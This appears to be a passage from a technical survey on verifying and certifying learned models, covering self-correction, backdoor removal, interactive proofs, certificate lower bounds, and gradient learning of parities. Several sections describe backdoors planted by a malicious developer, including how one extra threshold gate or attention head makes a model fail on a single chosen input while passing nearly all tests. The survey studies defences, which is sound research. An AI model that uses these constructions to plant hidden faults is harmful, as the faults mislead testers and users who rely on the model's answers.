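| Polynomial in x of degree at most d, modulo a prime above d + 1 | Interpolation from f at x + r, x + 2r, …, x + (d + 1)r | d + 1 |
| Product of x and y modulo N | f(x + r, y + s) − f(x + r, s) − f(r, y + s) + f(r, s) | 4 |

A vote can be wrong only if at least one of its calls to the model is wrong, so its error probability is at most the number of calls times the model's error rate ε. For quadratic polynomials, each vote uses seven calls, so if the model errs on 1% of inputs, a vote is wrong at most 7% of the time.

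Each call a self-corrector makes to the program should be uniformly random over all possible inputs. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates self-correction with a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n but fails on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the corrector chooses a random u, uses P to compute x + u and y − u, and uses P again to add the results. This works when the errors fall at random. But the last call always adds two numbers whose sum is x + y, so if P failed on every pair with that sum, which is only a fraction 1/n of all pairs, the last call would fail every time. Computing f(x + r, y + s) − f(r, s), where f is P's addition, r and s are random, and the subtraction is done outside P, avoids this because each call is uniformly random over all pairs.

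Most function classes don't allow self-correction, and the disagreement gap helps explain why. Suppose a method could correct every function in a class, starting from any model with an error rate of at most ε. If two functions g and h in the class disagreed on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a model that computed g perfectly would also be a model of h with an error rate of at most ε. The method would have to return both g's answer and h's answer on the inputs where they differ, which is impossible. So self-correction requires a disagreement gap above ε.

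For 32-bit numbers, "strictly larger" agrees with "at least as large" on all but one pair in 2^32, so no method can correct both functions from a higher error rate than that. Conjunctions, threshold functions and general circuits also include different functions that agree on almost all inputs. Even when all the functions in a class differ from each other on many inputs, we need a rule that connects the answer on x to answers on random inputs. No such rule is known for tasks like deciding whether a photograph shows a dog, and a model trained on photographs would probably perform badly on uniformly random pixels.

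### Removing planted faults without finding them

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to backdoors, faults that a malicious developer hides in a model so that it misbehaves on chosen inputs. Earlier work by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can plant backdoors that no efficient method can detect. Self-correction doesn't need to detect them, because it gets each answer from inputs that the developer could not predict. Randomised smoothing, a common defence, instead averages the model's answers over inputs near x, so a developer can control the answer on x by corrupting all of its neighbours, without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

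One of their methods applies when inputs are uniformly random and the correct answers are close to a function whose non-zero Fourier coefficients all have size at least τ. Decision trees that read only a few bits are examples of such functions. If the model's mean squared error is at most (τ/6)², each of its coefficients is within τ/3 of the function's. The model's coefficients therefore have size at most τ/3 where the function's are zero, and at least 2τ/3 elsewhere. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds a function's large coefficients by querying it, can separate the two groups. Except with negligible probability, it returns the same list of parities whatever else the developer did to the model. The defender then estimates the coefficients on the list from fresh labelled data and builds a new function from them.

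The theorem guarantees that the new function is almost exactly what the defender would get from a "canonical" clean procedure that depends only on the data, and that its average error is below a chosen bound. It doesn't guarantee the correct answer on every input. For 64-bit inputs and decision trees that read at most six bits, τ is 1/32, and the theorem allows the supplied model to err on at most about 1 in 147,000 inputs. At that limit, the bound on the new function's error rate is slightly more than 1 in 37,000, which still permits about 500 trillion wrong answers.

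They also cover linear functions of n real numbers. The parity formula fails here because subtracting a random point from x may give a point outside the allowed range. Their method draws two random points on a line through x, each uniformly distributed on its own, and extrapolates linearly from the model's answers at those points to predict the value at x. It repeats this and takes the median prediction. The number of queries doesn't grow with n, and the guarantee holds at every x. However, extrapolation magnifies small errors by a factor of order n, and in the basic version the developer can still control where the prediction falls within that margin of error.

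The defender can check the model's average error on random labelled data, but has to assume that the correct answers have the required structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that without this assumption, if the target could be any function, querying the supplied model is no better than learning again from random examples.

### Checking a hypothesis with help from an untrusted prover

A model's developer could also help prove that it is good. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies a verifier who exchanges messages with a prover that may lie. If the verifier knows that some function in the class makes no errors, it can easily check with random tests whether the proposed hypothesis is nearly as good. Otherwise, an error rate of 15% could be excellent or poor, depending on the best function in the class, which may be hard to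 find.

PAC verification has two requirements. If the prover is honest, the verifier must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a hypothesis whose loss is at most ε above the lowest loss in the class. If the prover is dishonest, the verifier may reject, but the probability that it accepts a hypothesis worse than this must be at most δ.

Their main example is the class of Fourier-sparse functions, which have at most t non-zero Fourier coefficients. The verifier has only random labelled examples, while the prover can query the target on any input. The verifier could estimate any one coefficient from the examples, but there are 2^n of them. Goldreich–Levin would find the large ones, but it needs queries that only the prover can make. The protocol lets the verifier check some of the prover's answers:

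1. The verifier takes a few random examples, secretly picks a bit position and flips that bit in each of them. It then tells the prover which set of inputs can be formed by adding the flipped inputs together.
2. For every input in this set and every bit position, the prover flips that bit and reports the target's answer on the result.
3. Flipping the secret bit again restores the original examples, whose answers the verifier already has. If any reported answer is wrong, the verifier rejects.
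4. The verifier uses the reported answers to find the parities with large coefficients. For each candidate, it decides whether the parity uses a given bit by a majority vote on whether flipping that bit changes the answer, much as in self-correction.

After many repetitions, the verifier estimates the coefficients of the listed parities from its own examples and combines them into a hypothesis. It needs the repetitions because a prover who lies on slightly more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for just one bit position may face only a τ/(4n) chance of rejection each time. Here the verifier wants to find every coefficient of size greater than τ. For 64 bits, τ = 0.1 and a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, the formulas give roughly 640,000 examples for the verifier and up to 55 trillion queries for the prover. Both numbers grow only polynomially, but the prover's is already very large.

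The protocol guarantees near-optimal error instead of zero error for several reasons. The target may not be Fourier-sparse, in which case even the best function in the class makes mistakes. The verifier also checks only a random sample of the prover's answers and estimates the coefficients from finite data. The theorem requires ε to be at least 4t × 2^(−n/10), which for a single parity on 64 bits is about 0.05 in mean squared error, where each wrong answer contributes 4 before averaging. If the target were known to be exactly a parity, a small error would be enough to identify it, because every other parity is wrong on half of all inputs, but this again requires an assumption about the target's class. The protocol assesses the hypothesis as a whole, unlike a proof attached to a single answer.

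The number of examples saved by the prover's help depends on the class. For one class of step functions with d steps, Goldwasser and colleagues show that learning takes on the order of d examples, while verification takes only about √d if the verifier accepts up to twice the best possible loss plus ε. For a single step that rises from 0 to 1, the prover points to a group of examples labelled 1 that all lie to the left of another group labelled 0. Any such step function gets one of the two groups entirely wrong, so the smaller group's share of the data is a lower bound on the best possible loss. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a class for which verification takes about as many examples as learning, whatever access the prover has.

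In Canetti and Karchmer's *Covert Learning* (2021), the untrusted party sits between the learner and the source of the answers and may alter them. If learning parity with noise is hard, as the paper assumes, its methods for learning noisy parities and decision trees hide from this intermediary what the learner is studying. With some random examples that it knows to be genuine, the learner can also detect harmful tampering. As in PAC verification, a learner who doesn't reject the answers very probably gets a hypothesis within ε of the best in its class.

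## Proofs that one extra component can make certification exponentially hard

Ten inputs certify a ten-bit parity if the tester already knows that the model computes some parity. The tester of a neural network has no such guarantee and has to consider a larger class, such as all the functions that circuits or transformers of a certain size can compute. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that small certificates rarely exist in these larger classes. If a class of threshold circuits allows even one gate more than the target needs, the only certificate for that target is the full list of inputs. They prove a similar result for transformers.

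### Deceivers that fail on different inputs

The proofs rely on a counting argument called the disjoint-disagreement principle. Suppose the class contains N deceivers, each wrong on at least one input, and no two are wrong on the same input. A test rules out only the deceivers wrong on the tested input, so it rules out at most one of the N. A certificate must rule out all N, so it needs at least N inputs.

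Goldman and Kearns used a special case of this argument for their class of single exceptions, where each input rules out exactly one wrong function. The lower bound of 8.6 billion tests for comparing 32-bit numbers holds for the same reason, because that class contains billions of threshold functions that each fail on a different pair.

Parities are at the opposite extreme. Any two wrong parities are both wrong on a quarter of all inputs, so no two of them have separate errors, and the principle gives a lower bound of only one test. The number of tests needed depends more on how much the errors overlap than on how many wrong functions there are. For a ten-bit parity, there are 1,023 wrong parities, but ten tests can rule them all out because each test halves the number of parities that remain. Ruling out 1,023 functions with separate errors would take 1,023 tests.

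### What one more threshold gate can do

The size of a threshold circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Suppose a circuit with at most s gates and depth at most d computes a target, where d is at least 2. We want to build many deceivers with at most s + 1 gates and depth at most d.

We first choose t of the n input bits. For each of the 2^t patterns these bits can take, the inputs with that pattern form a block. The blocks don't overlap, and each has 2^(n − t) inputs. Each block has its own deceiver, which is wrong on at least one input in the block and right on every input outside it.

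The extra gate detects whether the input is in the block. It gives weight 1 to each chosen bit that should be 1 and weight −1 to each chosen bit that should be 0, and its cut-off is the number of ones in the pattern. For the pattern 101 on the first three bits, the gate computes

x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2

The pattern 101 scores 2, and every other pattern scores at most 1, so the gate outputs 1 only in the right block.

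The extra gate then feeds into the circuit's output gate, with a weight large enough to outweigh everything else. If the output gate has weights w₁, …, wₘ and cut-off θ, a sufficient size is

M = |w₁| + … + |wₘ| + |θ| + 1

A connection of weight M forces the output to 1 throughout the block, and weight −M forces it to 0. Outside the block the extra gate outputs 0, so the circuit's output there is unchanged. For any target, one of the two constant outputs is wrong on at least half of the block, and the deceiver uses that one.

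The construction adds no depth because the extra gate reads only input bits and connects directly to the output gate. That path contains two gates, which is within the depth limit.

The 2^t deceivers err on disjoint sets of inputs, so every certificate has at least 2^t inputs. When t takes its largest possible value, n, each block is a single input and each deceiver is wrong only on that input, so a certificate must contain all 2^n inputs. Smaller values of t are useful when the tester will accept some mistakes.

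Two functions from earlier show how abruptly the number of tests can grow. Certifying the conjunction of ten bits takes 11 tests against all other threshold functions, which are the functions of a single gate, but all 1,024 against circuits with up to two gates. The function that accepts an input with exactly one or exactly ten ones has a certificate of 67 inputs against circuits with up to two gates, but needs all 1,024 against circuits with up to three. In both cases the model under test may be the same as before, and the number of tests grows because the tester has to consider a wider range of mistakes.

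### The ten-bit parity

The usual threshold circuit for the parity of all ten bits has ten hidden gates, h₁ to h₁₀, and an output gate. Gate hₖ outputs 1 when the input contains at least k ones, and the output gate computes

h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄ + … − h₁₀ ≥ 1

If the input has m ones, the first m hidden gates output 1 and the others output 0. Their alternating sum is 1 if m is odd and 0 if m is even, so the circuit computes parity with 11 gates and depth 2.

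To make a deceiver that fails only on 1110000000, we add a twelfth gate:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₄ − x₅ − … − x₁₀ ≥ 3

This gate outputs 1 on that input and 0 on the other 1,023. Connecting it to the output gate with weight −1 lowers the score on 1110000000 from 1 to 0, so the circuit answers 0 where the parity is 1. For an input with an even number of ones, a connection of weight 1 makes the circuit answer 1 where the parity is 0. The general formula gives M = 12, but a weight of size 1 is enough here because the original scores are close to the cut-off.

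Each of the 1,024 inputs has such a deceiver. Testing the ten inputs with a single 1, which certify the target among parities, rules out ten deceivers and leaves 1,014. One deceiver still fits the results after 1,023 inputs have been tested.

Most of this increase comes from dropping the assumption that the function is a parity. The twelfth gate is not a special boundary either. If the input bits can also connect directly to the output gate, as the theorem allows, parity needs only six gates. Write |x| for the number of ones in x. The output gate then computes

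|x| − 2(h₂ + h₄ + h₆ + h₈ + h₁₀) ≥ 1

An input with seven ones scores 7 − 6 = 1, and one with eight scores 8 − 8 = 0. Certification against seven-gate circuits therefore requires all 1,024 tests. The same design computes the parity of 64 bits with 33 gates, so certifying that function against 34-gate circuits requires all 2^64 inputs, although 64 inputs are enough to certify it among parity functions.

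### Other kinds of circuit

A single threshold gate can both recognise a long pattern and override the rest of the circuit. Doing the same with simpler gates takes more than one. The table lists how many extra gates are enough to force at least 2^t tests, and how many are enough to force all 2^64 tests on 64-bit inputs.

| Gates in the circuit | Extra gates for 2^t tests | Extra gates for all 64-bit inputs |
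|---|---|---|
| Threshold gates | 1 | 1 |
| AND and OR gates with any number of inputs | 2 | 2 |
| AND, OR and NOT gates with at most two inputs | 2t + 2 | 130 |

In circuits of AND and OR gates, one AND gate can detect a block if it can read both the input bits and their negations. To force the output to 1 inside the block, we can use a new OR gate to combine this detector with the circuit's old output. To force it to 0, we can use a new AND gate to combine the old output with an OR gate that outputs 0 only inside the block. Both versions add two gates and one level of depth. If negations count as gates, the construction can need up to t more gates.

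One gate is also enough here if the circuit's output gate is already an OR gate, because a detector can feed into it directly and force the answer 1 without adding depth. This produces only deceivers that wrongly accept. With t = n, there is one such deceiver for each input the target rejects, so a certificate must still include every rejected input.

If gates have at most two inputs, a circuit that detects a block must combine the chosen bits in pairs. A balanced tree of AND gates does this with t − 1 gates, plus up to t NOT gates, and its depth grows with log t. If the original circuit is at least as deep as the detector, the construction adds only one level. Twenty-two extra gates can force 1,024 tests, and the lower bound doubles with every two more gates until it reaches 2^n.

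The number of extra components therefore depends on how much each component can do. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis note that their one-gate result applies to threshold gates with whole-number weights, and that rewriting such a circuit with majority gates can change the gate count.

### One more attention head

Earlier work showed how threshold circuits can simulate certain transformers, but a transformer may be unable to compute some of the circuit deceivers, so the circuit theorem doesn't automatically apply to transformers. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore build the deceivers inside a transformer.

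The transformer reads exactly n bits and stores every number with finite precision. A table gives each position a starting vector that depends on the position and its bit value. Each layer then adds its results to the vector at each position. The entries of this vector are the coordinates of the residual stream. After the last layer, the model takes a weighted sum of the final position's coordinates, adds a constant, and outputs 1 if the result is at least 0.

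An attention head gives every position a score and a value. In ordinary transformers, the head averages all the values, giving more weight to those at positions with higher scores. This model uses hard attention, in which the head averages only the values at the positions with the highest score.

The deceivers need one more attention head in the last layer and six more residual coordinates. Four of the new coordinates hold a code that records whether a position is one of the t chosen ones and, if so, whether its bit matches the pattern. The new head reads only this code:

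| Position | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Not chosen | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen, and its bit matches | 1 | 1 |
| Chosen, but its bit does not match | 2 | 0 |

If any chosen bit doesn't match, the mismatched positions score highest and the head outputs 0. If all the chosen bits match, their positions score highest and the head outputs 1. For example, suppose the pattern requires bits 1 and 3 to be 1. On 1011, positions 1 and 3 both score 1 and have value 1, so the head outputs 1. On 1001, position 3 scores 2 and has value 0, so the head outputs 0. The head therefore detects the block, as the extra threshold gate does.

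The last two coordinates each receive a copy of the head's output. If the input is in the block, the final step adds the largest number the format can hold to the original result, or subtracts it, depending on which answer the deceiver should give. It does this twice because a single subtraction might bring a very large result down only to 0, which still counts as the answer 1. The second subtraction makes it negative. The rest of the network gives the new coordinates zero weight, so its computation doesn't change.

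As with threshold circuits, t can be as large as n, so every target the original architecture computes needs all 2^n inputs to be certified against the extended architecture. The minimum precision does not grow with n, and the number of layers stays the same. If a transformer with the original architecture can compute ten-bit parity, certifying that parity against transformers with the extra head and coordinates takes all 1,024 inputs.

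The theorem treats each input length separately, so it does not establish whether a model that is right on short strings must also be right on long ones. It also does not cover the soft attention used in ordinary transformers. A soft head with widely separated scores behaves almost like a hard one, so a similar construction probably works there, but that would need its own proof.

### Why the result is not trivial

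This lower bound is meaningful because at least one target in the smaller class does not need exponentially many tests, as the halving argument shows. Threshold circuits with s gates on n bits compute at most 2^(O(s(n + s)²)) functions, so at least one of those functions has a certificate on the order of s(n + s)² inputs. This size is polynomial in n when s is, but allowing one more gate raises the same function's certificate size to 2^n. The function with the 67-input certificate is an explicit example.

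The halving argument also applies to transformers. If a transformer has polynomially many parameters and its precision grows only like log n, some function it computes has a polynomial certificate. Adding the extra head and six coordinates means that certifying the same function takes exponentially many examples.

The enlarged class must also contain a function with a small certificate. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers only functions that the smaller class could already compute. In a class of threshold circuits with at most s + 1 gates, a function can have a certificate shorter than the full list of inputs only if it needs all s + 1 gates at the permitted depth. This condition is unlikely to hold in practice, because developers usually choose a network larger than necessary and rarely know the smallest one that would work.

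Goldman and Kearns left open whether polynomial-size circuits built from AND and OR gates, without negation, have a polynomial teaching dimension. Servedio (2001) proved in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that the teaching dimension is exponential even for formulas of this kind, in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate. The teaching dimension is the certificate size of the hardest target, so most targets people care about could still be easy to certify. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's result about spare capacity is stronger in this respect. It rules out that possibility for their enlarged classes because the lower bound holds for every target that fits in the smaller class.

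Worst-case hardness can depend on a single function. Goldman and Kearns prove that if the hardest target in a class of M functions needs M − 1 examples, removing one function leaves a class in which every target needs at most one example. Removing one target from a class of circuits would not have this effect, because the other targets of the smaller class would still be hard.

Servedio also answered their question about how hard it is to find a smallest certificate for functions with short natural descriptions. Computing the size of such a certificate is NP-hard even for intersections of two halfspaces, which are functions that accept an input when two weighted sums both reach their cut-offs.

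### An earlier example with one spare term

Spare capacity has the same effect in a simpler setting, the formulas that join several conditions, called terms, with "or". *DNF are Teachable in the Average Case*, an earlier paper by Lee, Servedio and Wan, gives a family of targets that become much harder to certify when the class allows one more term than the targets use.

For example, divide 30 bits into ten groups of three, and let the target accept an input if all three bits in at least one group are 1. This formula has ten terms, one for each group. If the class allows at most ten terms, 40 tests certify the target. For each group, one test sets only that group's three bits to 1, and three more tests each change one of those bits to 0. The target accepts the first input and rejects the other three. A formula that passes these four tests must contain a term that requires exactly those three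 bits. A formula that passes all 40 tests must therefore contain all ten of the target's terms and can have no others, so it matches the target on every input.

Now suppose the class allows eleven terms. Choose one bit from each group, set these ten bits to 0, and set the other twenty to 1. The target rejects this input because no group is complete. Adding an eleventh term that requires those twenty bits to be 1 gives a deceiver that accepts it. Any other input that the new term accepts has an additional 1, which completes a group, so the target accepts it too. The deceiver is therefore wrong on only one input, and a certificate must include that input to rule out this deceiver. There are 3^10 ways to choose the ten bits, and each gives a different input, so the certificate size rises from at most 40 to at least 59,049.

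Lee and colleagues nevertheless prove that the average certificate size is small, on the order of ns for formulas with at most s terms on n bits. Almost all functions in the class need all s terms, so there is no room for another, and the exceptions are too few to raise the average much. Lee and colleagues also prove the same bound for formulas that may include negated bits.

As with threshold functions, the average is a poor guide to the targets developers want. These are usually simple compared with what the network could compute, so they are among the exceptions that leave some of its capacity unused.

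### Allowing some mistakes

A tester might settle for a guarantee that the model makes few mistakes. Whether this helps depends on whether "few" means a number of inputs or a fraction of them.

Suppose the guarantee is that every function that fits the tests makes at most R mistakes. Deceivers that fail on a single input no longer matter when R is 1 or more, but the same construction with larger blocks gives deceivers with more mistakes. If t bits define the blocks, each deceiver is wrong on at least 2^(n − t − 1) inputs. If that number is greater than R, the tests must still rule out every deceiver, which takes at least 2^t of them. Choosing the largest suitable t shows that the tester needs at least

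2^(n − 2) / R

tests, as long as R is at least 1 and less than 2^(n − 2).

For ten-bit parity with one permitted mistake, fixing eight bits and leaving two free gives a block of four inputs, two with parity 0 and two with parity 1. A deceiver that gives the same answer throughout the block makes two mistakes, one more than permitted. There are 256 blocks, so certification still takes at least 256 tests. On 64-bit inputs, guaranteeing at most a million mistakes takes at least 8.8 trillion tests, or about 279 years at a thousand tests a second. If the number of permitted mistakes, R, grows only polynomially with n, the number of tests remains exponential.

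Certifying a fixed, nonzero error rate takes far fewer tests than certifying zero error. If the tester will accept errors on 1% of inputs, the block construction gives a lower bound of only 32 tests, whether the inputs have 10 bits or 64, because deceivers with smaller blocks are wrong on no more than 1% of inputs. As explained earlier, about (ln M)/ε well-chosen tests are enough for a class of M functions and an error rate of ε. For all the functions that a network with a million 16-bit weights can compute, that is about 1.1 billion tests at an error rate of 1%, however long the inputs are. Like an exact certificate, this guarantee still holds if the developer trained on the tests.

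On 64-bit inputs, however, a 1% error rate permits about 180 quadrillion mistakes, which may all be in one group of inputs. For example, less than 1% of inputs begin with a given seven-bit pattern. A model that answered 0 on all of these and computed parity correctly on the rest would still meet the guarantee, but a user whose inputs all began with that pattern would get wrong answers half the time.

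### Functions a network can compute and functions training produces

These theorems cover every function that the architecture can compute with some choice of weights, however unlikely training is to find them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open "whether the biases of the training process restrict the hypotheses that arise". They also trained transformers to recognise correct additions and examined the mistakes of those that passed long checks, but they caution that the experiment does not show how certificate size grows for trained models.

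There is reason to doubt that ordinary training would produce the particular deceivers in the proof. Suppose an extra gate outputs 1 on only one input, and that input is not in the training data. The gate is off on every training example, so its connection to the output doesn't affect the training loss. Nothing in the data would push training to give that connection a large weight or to tune the gate to that input. Random initialization could in principle produce such a gate, but this seems extremely unlikely for long inputs.

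That makes the lower bound less worrying for ordinary training, but it doesn't provide a small certificate. The disjoint-disagreement principle applies to any set of wrong functions whose errors don't overlap, whatever causes them. A short list of tests could catch every wrong model if training tends to produce the same few faults, such as mishandling a particular carry in addition. But if each wrong model fails on inputs that the others get right, the number of tests has to grow with the number of wrong models that training can produce.

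Training also may not favour the target over other functions that fit the data. György and colleagues argue that learners trained to minimise average error pick up statistical shortcuts even when the target is a linear classifier on bits.

In principle, a tester can define the class as every function that one training program might produce. If the program is deterministic apart from a 32-bit random seed, it can produce at most 2^32 functions, so about 4.3 billion tests are enough to separate the target from all the wrong functions, however long the inputs are. Far fewer tests may be enough if many of the wrong functions fail on the same inputs. But the obvious way to choose the tests is to train a model with every seed and find an error in each wrong one. Changing the data or the code could also produce wrong functions that those tests don't catch.

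The larger class is the right one when the tester does not trust the developer. The proof explicitly shows how to add a deceiver to a working circuit or transformer, so a malicious developer does not have to rely on training to produce one. The developer can choose one 64-bit input, add the detector for it, and deliver a model that is right on all the others. A tester who sees only the model's answers has almost no chance of finding the wrong one.

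## Whether gradient training reaches a parity exactly

A small neural network can compute the parity of any chosen subset of n input bits, and n suitable examples determine which bits were chosen. Gaussian elimination finds those bits quickly. Gradient training, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that lowers its average loss, usually fails to find them when the parity uses many bits.

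### A small network is enough

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) describes a network that computes the parity of k chosen bits with one hidden layer of k + 1 ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant if the result is positive, and 0 otherwise. If m of the chosen bits are 1, hidden unit j, for j from 0 to k, outputs 2(m − j) + 1 when m is at least j, and 0 otherwise. The output layer gives unit 0 a weight of 1 and every other unit j a weight of 4j(−1)^j. The network outputs the weighted sum, which is 1 if m is even and −1 if m is odd. For example, with k = 3 and m = 3, the hidden units output 7, 5, 3 and 1, the output weights are 1, −4, 8 and −12, and the sum is 7 − 20 + 24 − 12 = −1.

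Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, prove that n hidden ReLU units are enough to compute the parity of n bits if the output also has a constant term. They then trained such networks on all 2^n inputs, but a network with 10 hidden units failed to learn ten-bit parity. Missing data can't explain this failure, because the training set contained all 1,024 inputs with their correct answers, so any function other than the target gets at least one example wrong. Networks with more units than necessary did better. The evidence is limited to three runs for each input length, and training on ten bits stopped after 200 passes through the data without improvement, which may have been too early.

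Peri and colleagues had more success with networks that multiply pairs of activations. If we write each bit as 1 or −1, a parity is the product of its bits, so these networks can compute it directly. The networks reached perfect accuracy on all inputs up to the largest number of bits their depth allowed, and fell to chance beyond it.

### Average measurements reveal very little

The usual explanation for the difficulty uses the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns introduced in the 1990s. In this model, the learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over all inputs, accurate to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Each component of the gradient of a network's average loss is an average of this kind, up to a scaling factor.

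Suppose the inputs are uniformly random, and write the label as y = χₛ(x), which is 1 when the hidden vector s gives an even count and −1 when it gives an odd count. Since y takes only two values, we can write any query as

φ(x, y) = a(x) + b(x)·y

The average of a(x) is the same for every target. The average of b(x)χₛ(x) is the Fourier coefficient of b for s, and the squares of these coefficients add up to at most 1 over all 2^n parities, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a coefficient larger than τ in absolute value. For all the others, the average of a(x) is an accurate enough answer, so the learner finds out only that the target is not one of those parities.

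With 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a million, a query rules out at most 10^12 of about 1.3 × 10^30 parities. A billion queries rule out fewer than one in a billion of them. The learner needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially small tolerance (Zhao 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*). Gaussian elimination avoids this limit because it works with individual examples and adds particular equations together.

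Gradient training has difficulty reaching a parity because any two different parities disagree on half of all inputs, which is also why a learned parity is easy to test. A network that computes the parity of 99 of the 100 correct bits is right only half the time, so its average loss is no lower than that of a network that computes any other wrong parity.

Learning a parity can be hard even without bad local minima, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) represents the parity of n bits as a tree of n − 1 exclusive-or operations and proves that, for this kind of model, no minimum-norm local minima of this sort obstruct learning. Even when the model has half learned the parity, there is a path that lowers the loss. But any such path has order at least n/2, and learning may still be very difficult from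 there.

### Training on one fixed parity

The statistical-query result leaves two gaps. It shows that every learner fails on some parity, but a developer may care about a specific one, such as the parity of all n bits. A program that always returns that parity would succeed, so any proof of failure on it has to specify the network and the training method. The result also allows an adversary to choose the errors in the answers, but ordinary gradient descent has no adversary.

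Shoshani and Shamir prove a result for any fixed parity of sufficient size. Their network has one hidden layer of w ReLU units and receives uniformly random inputs of n bits. It starts with Gaussian random weights of variance σ². At each of T steps, training computes the exact gradient of the average loss, moves the weights against it with step size η, and adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance σ². If N(x) is the network's output, the loss is

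F = −average of N(x)χₛ(x)

A network that always outputs 0 has F = 0, and one that equals the parity has F = −1. Suppose that n is at least 30 and that the number of bits in the parity, k, is at least 72 times the larger of ln(6wnσ) and ln(5wnσ²(T + 1)). Then after T steps

|F| < e^(−k/18)

except with probability at most (η√T/(2σ) + T + 2)·e^(−k/18).

A network with 3,001 hidden units is large enough to compute the parity of all 3,000 bits of a 3,000-bit input. Yet over a million steps of gradient training with σ = 1 and η = 1, its loss stays within 10^(−72) of 0 with probability above 1 − 10^(−66).

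The proof shows that the gradient is tiny for almost all random weights. Its size depends on how strongly the parity correlates with a single threshold unit. If a unit gives equal weight to all k bits of the parity, the correlation can be as large as about 1/√k, which is 0.1 for 100 bits. With Gaussian random weights, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−k/4), so for 100 bits the correlation is typically below one in 100,000. The added noise is then much larger than the gradient, so the weights move almost as they would with no gradient and are very unlikely to reach the small regions where the gradient is large.

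These conditions differ from ordinary training. The noise added at each step has the same variance as the initial weights. Practitioners rarely use this loss, and they compute gradients from batches of examples instead of from the exact average. With σ = 1 and a million steps, the theorem applies only to parities of more than 1,300 bits, although training fails in experiments on much shorter ones.

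Shoshani and Shamir extend the result to squared loss only for a network with a single ReLU unit. One unit can't compute a parity, but for even k ≥ 4 some setting of its weights brings the loss at least 1/(8k²) below the trivial value of 1. Under noisy gradient descent, the loss stays exponentially close to 1. They conjecture that parities are hard for a very broad range of architectures, with or without sampled batches, but nobody has identified that range.

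### Gradient training that imitates elimination

An informal argument supports a much broader claim. Suppose a developer chooses the architecture, initial weights and training settings before someone else chooses the hidden subset at random. According to this claim, any network of polynomial size, trained for polynomially many steps, has only an exponentially small probability of reaching even 51% accuracy. The part of each update that depends on the hidden subset has a typical size of about 2^(−n/2), which is about 10^(−15) for 100 bits. The random choice of examples adds noise that shrinks only with the square root of their number, so a batch of a million examples still has noise of about 10^(−3). The updates would therefore contain almost no information about the hidden subset.

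The argument is flawed because this noise depends on the target. Training computes it from real examples and their labels, and slightly more than 100 random examples are enough to determine the subset. A suitable network can extract this information. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) proves that gradient training on batches can simulate any learning algorithm that uses random examples, including Gaussian elimination, if the gradients are precise enough for the batch size. This extends a result by Abbe and Sandon for batches of one example.

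The simulation works when bρ is small enough, where b is the batch size and ρ is the precision, meaning the size of the rounding error in the gradient. When bρ² is large enough, training can learn only what statistical queries can. In a batch of 10,000, one example changes the average gradient by roughly 1/10,000, so the rounding error must be smaller than that to preserve the example's contribution. The average varies randomly between batches by about 1/100, and a rounding error much larger than that hides everything except the overall average.

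The broad claim is therefore false, because some networks do learn random parities by gradient training in polynomial time. However, Shoshani and Shamir describe these networks' architecture and initial weights as contrived, because they make the network run a general-purpose computer that carries out elimination. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain why ordinary networks fail, since 32-bit arithmetic is accurate to about one part in 17 million. A better explanation is that ordinary networks aren't designed to store individual examples and combine them as equations.

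Ran Raz proved that learning an unknown parity over n bits from random examples read one at a time requires either memory on the order of n² bits or exponentially many examples, even with unlimited computing power. Elimination stores up to n equations of n bits each, so it uses about the minimum memory. *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities* (Kol, Raz and Tal, 2016) extends this result to parities on exactly k bits, where k is at most n/2, and shows that the learner needs either memory on the order of nk bits or a number of examples exponential in k. These bounds don't explain the failures of ordinary training either, because the ReLU network that computes the parity of all n bits has about n² weights.

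### Parities on a few bits, and labels for each step

Gradient training does much better when the parity uses only a few bits. There are 230,300 parities on exactly 4 of 50 bits, compared with about 10^15 on any number of them. The true subset's effect on the gradient is then large enough to measure from a realistic number of examples.

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) describes a result by Barak and colleagues in which gradient descent learns such parities in polynomial time. The gradients for the relevant bits differ slightly from those for the rest, and training gradually amplifies the difference. Accuracy stays flat for a long time meanwhile, so a developer who watches only accuracy may stop training too early.

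Singh and colleagues study how large the network must be to find the subset. Once the subset is known, a network whose width depends only on k can compute the parity. Finding the subset takes either more examples or hidden units that start out more varied. They measure this variety by effective width, roughly the number of independent directions needed to approximate the units' initial responses. For fixed k, the effective width times the number of fresh examples must be on the order of n^(k − 1), up to logarithmic factors. With 3 relevant bits out of 100, this product is about 10,000, ignoring constants, so increasing the effective width from 10 to 100 would cut the examples needed from about 1,000 to about 100.

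Their lower bound assumes that the hidden layer can't change if all its feedback is zero. Their matching construction identifies the subset exactly, but it uses an update rule designed for this purpose. Experiments with standard training tend to use very small subsets. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, trains networks on parities of 2 out of 400 bits, 3 out of 100 and 4 out of 50. It also notes that this task can produce grokking, in which a network fits its training examples long before it does well on new ones.

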